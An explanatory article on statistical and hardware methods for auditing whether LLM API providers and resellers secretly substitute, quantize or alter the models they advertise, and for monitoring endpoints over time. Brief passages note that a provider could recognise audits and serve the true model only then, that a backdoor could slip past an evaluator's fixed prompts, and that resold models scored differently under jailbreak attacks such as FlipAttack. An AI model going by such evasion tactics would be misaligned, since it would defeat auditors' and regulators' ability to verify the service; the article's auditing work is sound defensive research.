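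All these methods assume that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A provider that recognizes an audit could use the right model for it and a cheaper one for other customers. The Hamming MMD test is vulnerable to this because it sends each prompt many times, which few ordinary users do. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, therefore warns that passing it doesn't prove a provider serves customers the model it claims to.

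### Ranking each answer

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, to work with ordinary prompts sent only once. It has five steps:

1. The auditor sends 100 user prompts to the API and gets one answer to each.
2. The auditor's own copy of the model writes 100 answers to each prompt.
3. The copy scores every answer. At each position it ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used. Predictable answers score low and surprising ones score high.
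4. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the API's answer falls among the local ones. If it scores higher than 73 of the 100, its rank is 0.73. A random draw settles ties.
5. The auditor tests whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere among the local answers. If it runs a different model, the ranks tend to bunch up. The final step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted ranks r₍₁₎, r₍₂₎, … and n evenly spaced points:

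ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Because the test reduces each answer to one score, it would not distinguish two models whose answers are equally surprising under the reference model. Zhu and colleagues chose this score because it separated models best out of five candidates.

They compared the test with the Hamming MMD test by replacing a growing share of answers with those of a quantized copy of the model. The table gives the average power as that share rises from 0 to 100 percent (the area under the power curve). A test that flagged 5 percent of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

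| Quantized copy | Rank-based test | Hamming MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank-based test has a clear advantage on 4-bit Gemma and smaller ones on the other 4-bit models. Both tests used 100 API answers, fewer than the 250 in most of Gao and colleagues' simulations. Which test does better can also change with the prompts. On programming tasks, the Hamming MMD test did better on 4-bit Gemma, scoring 0.170 against 0.136 for the rank-based test.

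The test works only for open models, because the auditor needs the model's weights to generate 10,000 local answers. Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knows exactly how the test works. The test is more sensitive to a wrong temperature than the Hamming MMD test is. They consider this an advantage, since customers usually choose the temperature, but it becomes a problem when the provider uses an undocumented setting.

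### Counting atypical answers

An auditor can avoid diluting the substitute's answers in an average by looking for individual answers that the right model would hardly ever give. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are of this kind and none of the right model's are. At 20 percent substitution, a tenth of all answers reveal the substitution, and the chance of finding none in 30 answers is 0.9³⁰, or 4 percent. At 10 percent substitution, 60 answers give about the same chance. Halving the substituted fraction therefore doubles the number of answers needed, whereas with the MMD it quadruples the number.

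Zhang and colleagues use this approach with requests for random digits and strings, because each model's answers to such requests have their own biases. Among pairs of models that these requests could separate well enough, the test detected 30 percent substitution 85 percent of the time, with a false positive rate of 1.7 percent.

*API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, looks for atypical answers to ordinary prompts. Honest providers choose temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens, penalize repeated words and add default system prompts, usually without documenting any of it. The test is meant to allow for this variation by using a composite null hypothesis, like Gao and colleagues' null of fp32 or fp16, but with a pool of 16 to 19 configurations.

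The auditor first scores each API answer with their own copy of the model. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The copy also gives the surprisal to expect at each position if it were choosing the token itself. The score adds these up over the whole answer:

z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An answer from the right model at the right temperature should have a z near 0. If z followed a normal distribution, only about 1 in 740 such answers would have a z above 3.

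Next the auditor fits the temperature. A provider that samples at a higher temperature than the auditor assumed will return more surprising answers, which raises every z. The auditor tries each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the batch's scores sum to nearly zero. This removes a shift that all the answers share, but a few answers from another model will still stand out.

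Finally, the auditor counts the answers with z above 3. To decide how many to tolerate, they simulate honest audits under each configuration in the pool and find the count that 95 percent of that configuration's audits do not exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers in the main experiments.

TokenRhythm tried this on 26 endpoints that it classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false positive rate was 6.9 percent. The company based its classification on the providers' descriptions and a short check that the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. It did not verify the weights, so if one of the 26 was secretly substituting a model, any pass it received was counted as a success.

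To measure power, TokenRhythm mixed API answers from cheaper or older models with genuine answers from its own copies. With 200 requests, 10 percent of them answered by a substitute, the method detected the main Qwen substitute 33 percent of the time when answers were short and 69 percent when they were long. For Gemma, the figures were 89 and 100 percent. TokenRhythm compared its method with the Hamming MMD test and the rank-based test only on short answers, where those two tests detected no substitution.

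Those zeros should be interpreted cautiously because TokenRhythm adapted the rival tests itself. It recalibrated both to its own pool of honest configurations and gave the Hamming MMD test two answers per prompt instead of ten. In a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt, the Hamming MMD test still detected nothing, even at 25 percent substitution. The wide pool probably explains much of this, because neither older test can adjust for temperature, so each needs a threshold high enough for every temperature in the pool. Without its temperature adjustment, *API-TAIL*'s detection rate also fell to zero in three of the four main settings.

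The test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release Qwen3.6-27B, when it came from its developer's own platform and wrote long answers. The detection rate was zero at 10 percent substitution and never rose above 7 percent, even with 400 requests and 25 percent substitution. The test had caught the same model 69 percent of the time when the answers came from another provider, so how a substitute is served can matter as much as which model it is.

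### What counts as honest

The threshold is the highest one that any honest configuration requires, so counting another configuration as honest can raise it but never lower it. The test can detect fewer substitutions when the threshold is higher.

Leaving configurations out of the pool can also lead the test to accuse an honest provider. When TokenRhythm removed the five with repetition or presence penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9 percent of short-answer audits, up from 3.5 percent. The pool also included a default system prompt, but the test still flagged an endpoint whose provider openly documented adding a different one. It did so in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

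The trade-off is clearest with quantization. *API-TAIL* counts 8-bit and 4-bit copies as honest. For the three Qwen endpoints that declared 4-bit weights, it raised a flag in at most 0.3 percent of audits. Gao and colleagues accepted only fp32 and fp16, and their own 4-bit (nf4) copies failed every time. A provider serving the same 4-bit model could therefore pass one audit and fail the other.

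## What can users, auditors and regulators do with a result?

A provider that serves a 4-bit copy of a model has misdescribed its service only if it promised something else. The case against a provider therefore starts with what it declared, and a failed test is one of several steps in making that case.

| Step | Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Which model, precision and settings did the provider promise? | Product pages, documentation, contract |
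| Reference | Does the auditor have a faithful sample of that service? | Published weights, or answers from a trusted source |
| Rejection | Do the endpoint's answers differ from the reference? | The equality test |
| Cause | What produced the difference? | Further tests, the provider's records |
| Harm | Did customers get worse or less safe answers? | Benchmarks, reading the answers |
| Intent | Did the provider know? | Internal messages and decisions |

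A rejection by the equality test does not identify the cause, but other statistics can help find it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) first tests for an inconsistency, then looks for the candidate model that best explains the answers. That candidate can still be wrong if the true model is not on the list. No test of the text can determine the provider's intent because, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a provider may replace a model through misconfiguration, to control costs, or to mislead.

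How much evidence someone needs depends on what they want to do. A customer who can easily switch providers can act on the rejection alone, since a mistaken switch does little harm. Anyone who publicly accuses a provider of swapping models also needs to show what caused the rejection, and an accusation of fraud requires evidence of intent.

### What an audit of resellers could prove

*Real Money, Fake Models* shows how hard the later steps are. It examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. These services do not document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers.

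The researchers audited eight models at each of three resellers, or 24 endpoints, between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83 percent) matched a model other than the one they advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but only loosely.

Some of the mismatches look like cheap substitutes, such as one reseller's GPT-4o-mini, which resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Others are harder to explain as cost-cutting. One reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. At two resellers, GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that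 small should have done much worse, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers answered the mathematics problems with a different model.

In a trial on six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest service 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of substitutions. The equality test had a similar false positive rate, 4.67 percent, but missed 18.67 percent of substitutions. On the resellers' endpoints, it rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons.

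Under the paper's rule, those rejections do not establish the cause or identify the model behind an endpoint. A fingerprint counts as evidence of substitution only if it matches a specific other model, and even then it is not proof. The paper calls this mismatch with the claimed model a "deceptive model claim" but adds that the term does not establish the operator's intent. The label is easy to misread because "deceptive" usually implies intent.

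An auditor who checks only whether an API serves the right model can miss poor performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37 percent, against 83.82 percent through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason before answering.

The paper recommends that researchers choosing a service avoid any endpoint that fails one of four checks: the fingerprint, the equality test, steady accuracy and response times over three sessions, and a verifiable legal registration. This rule is reasonable for avoiding risk, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a provider, because an honest one has four chances to fail.

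### Closed models and safety approval

Outsiders cannot run GPT-5 or Claude themselves, so they need another source for the reference distribution, such as a second endpoint for the same model. *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect reseller with the official API, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. The auditor keeps questions that the official model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. The method detected all 155 substitutions tested and flagged none of 16 honest controls. With only 16 controls, a method with a 17 percent false positive rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none. The comparison also does not test the official API itself. If the developer quantizes its own model, a reseller that forwards requests to the official API will still match.

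A second option is to compare the endpoint's current outputs with a sample the auditor took earlier, but if the provider was already serving a substitute model at that time, the substitute becomes the reference.

The third option is to use answers that a trusted party collected and kept, which matters most for safety evaluation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that regulators assess compliance at the start and then assume that the API keeps serving the same model. If the provider later changes the model, the assessment describes a model the public no longer uses. An evaluator who kept a set of answers and the exact settings could test the public endpoint against them at any time. A pass would not rule out every dangerous change, because someone could add a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers) without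 altering the answers to the evaluator's prompts.

The reseller audit suggests how far a safety result can shift. The researchers tried to make models comply with harmful requests and scored the answers for harmfulness. Under an attack called FlipAttack, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. Someone who tested the model through a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk. A reseller test can also overstate the risk. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at one reseller and 0.02 at the official API, though both scores are low.

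An approval that covers only the weights would also miss changes to the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the platform X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Tracking a single token

An approval can go out of date at any time, so someone has to keep checking. Chauvin and colleagues made this cheap by using log probabilities. Their monitor sends the prompt "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly from one request to the next, partly because the server processes each request alongside other customers'. The monitor therefore averages them over many requests. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in two periods, and n tokens appear in the lists, the test statistic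 is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

A permutation test turns S into a p-value, as in the Hamming MMD test.

Log probabilities carry far more information than sampled tokens. Suppose a token's probability falls from 50 to 49 percent. An auditor who sees only sampled tokens needs about 20,000 answers from before the change and another 20,000 from after it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With log probabilities, the auditor can read the change almost directly.

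Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered copies of five open models. The alterations ranged from a single step of fine-tuning to the removal of all the weights. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost of a year's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
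| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Hamming MMD test | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and a rate of one new answer to each prompt every hour. The tests compared two sets of ten answers per prompt, so each set takes ten hours to collect at that rate.

The set of alterations favours sensitive methods because many of the changes are tiny. When weights were deleted, the Hamming MMD test reached an AUC of 0.9 only after half of them were removed, while log-probability tracking reached it after about a thousandth or less were removed. A customer may not care about a change that small.

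The method depends on the provider's cooperation. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23 percent) returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Hourly tests and false alarms

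Frequent testing creates a statistical problem. A monitor that tests every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. If α is 0.01 and the endpoint never changes, the expected number of false alarms is

8,760 × 0.01 ≈ 88 a year

The standard Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at or below 5 percent, each of the 8,760 tests would need a threshold of 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0000057. A permutation test with ten answers per group cannot produce a p-value that low. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 answers into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups leaves the statistic unchanged, so the p-value is never below 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. The corrected test could not detect a change even if the provider replaced the whole model. Larger samples solve this, but the auditor then needs at least 175,000 shuffles per test to reach a p-value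 below the threshold.

A second test on fresh answers is more practical. If each alarm triggers an independent test at the same α, the expected number of false alarms falls from 88 a year to fewer than one. The second test can be more thorough because it runs rarely. An audit with *API-TAIL*, for example, costs less than $0.16 in API charges.

In their own monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared each run of 24 hourly answers with the next and recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule filters out most noise, but its false positive rate is unknown, and it could miss a change that a provider phased in over many days.

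Researchers followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Fireworks AI had nine changes across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. At least one of the 37 changes was probably harmless, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a superficial edit to the software that splits text into tokens.

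The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. With a detector this sensitive, these disclosures could include routine software updates, so customers would need a way to pick out the changes that matter.

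### Monitoring without log probabilities

In February 2026 largely the same team published a method, B3IT, that needs only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes how it uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. If the model gives the two tokens scores z₁ and z₂, and no other token has a real chance, then at temperature T the probability of the first is

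p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time. If a small change to the model then raises z₁ by 0.05, p₁ rises only to 51 percent at temperature 1, which is hard to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 99 percent, and a few answers are enough to reveal the change. If the two tokens were not tied, the low temperature hides the change instead, because the model gives the same answer before and after.

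Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but computers round the scores, and their small errors vary between runs. The auditor finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. They then collect 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later compare three new answers per prompt with that reference.

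On a similar set of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. The Hamming MMD test, run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at that budget and 0.88 at $67 a year. The researchers found border inputs for 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. B3IT fails where a provider hides the start of the answer, as Amazon Bedrock does with the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

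The team also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. Eight endpoints changed, and Together AI's public changelog explains one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An equality test would have correctly flagged this as a swap, although Together had announced it.

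### What a cooperating provider can offer

Publishing a changelog is the easiest way for a provider to cooperate. Declaring precision and settings is nearly as easy, and it changes how to interpret a test result, because a difference from the reference may match what the provider declared. In *DiFR*'s spot check of Llama 3.1 8B, Silicon Flow's answers were about as far from the 16-bit reference as an 8-bit copy's, which matched the 8-bit weights it advertised. Cerebras and Deepinfra diverged more. The researchers inspected the answers and found that both services used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the gap.

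Log probabilities give auditors more information, but they also reveal details that providers want to keep private, such as a model's internal dimensions. In March 2025, four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no log probabilities: Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic.

Providers could also share the random seed they use for sampling. Many systems pick a token by adding random noise gᵢ to each token's score ℓᵢ and choosing the highest total:

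zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

The seed determines the noise, so an auditor who has the seed and the weights can recompute every total and check whether the provider's token had the highest one. In *DiFR*'s experiments with honest providers, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. When a token doesn't match, the auditor measures how far its total fell below the highest. A small gap suggests rounding, while many large gaps suggest a different model or different settings. This method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens of output. Because it requires the weights, outsiders can't use it on closed models, but developers can use it to check their own services.

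Trusted hardware could cover closed models too. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software and weights it has loaded. The statement can identify the weights by a hash, a short code computed from the file, without revealing them. A regulator could then check that the public service runs the same file that the evaluators tested. Cai and colleagues measured the cost for Llama-3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU:

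| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without | With | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% |
| Delay before first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% |

The last row matters most to a busy provider, which charges by the token. These figures come from one small model, and a model spread over many GPUs might behave differently. Adoption is the larger obstacle. Providers need suitable hardware and a reason to offer attestation. Customers need open software and a trustworthy list of hashes to compare against, and they have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but according to *DiFR*, one such system would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter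 model.

### Who finds the cause and who answers for it

Developers of open models are well placed to check the companies hosting their models, because they know the intended settings. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, publishes tools for this. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes one that sends official prompts to a host and compares its tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API. *DiFR* reports that some hosts of Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it added a broader tool and published reference scores, along with the temperature and length limits used to produce them. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it helps that others can run the tools.

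When a developer serves its own closed model, outsiders mostly depend on its account of what went wrong. Infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded which models were affected and when fixes went out. Willison (2025) quotes the company's later assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. An equality test could have confirmed that the answers had changed, but it could not have verified that assurance.

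The test might not even have confirmed that there was a change. At the peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. By the square rule for mixtures, the MMD would have been 2.6 percent of what it would have been if the bugs had affected every request, so an auditor would have needed about 39 times as many completions.

A test of the API would have found nothing wrong during a new wave of quality complaints in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in products built on the model, including its coding tool Claude Code, and says that the API was unaffected. The complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits afterwards.

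A provider's obligations to its customers depend first on what it promised. Cai and colleagues say that undisclosed substitution breaks an implicit contract with the user. This principle is easy to apply when a provider sells one company's model under another's name, but harder to apply to quantization, because the provider and user can disagree about whether the name "Llama 3.1 8B" implies 16-bit weights. The provider would settle the question before any test by declaring the version, precision and default settings in writing.

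Even when a breach is clear, customers can do little about it if they can't find the provider. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*, and only one reseller had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.
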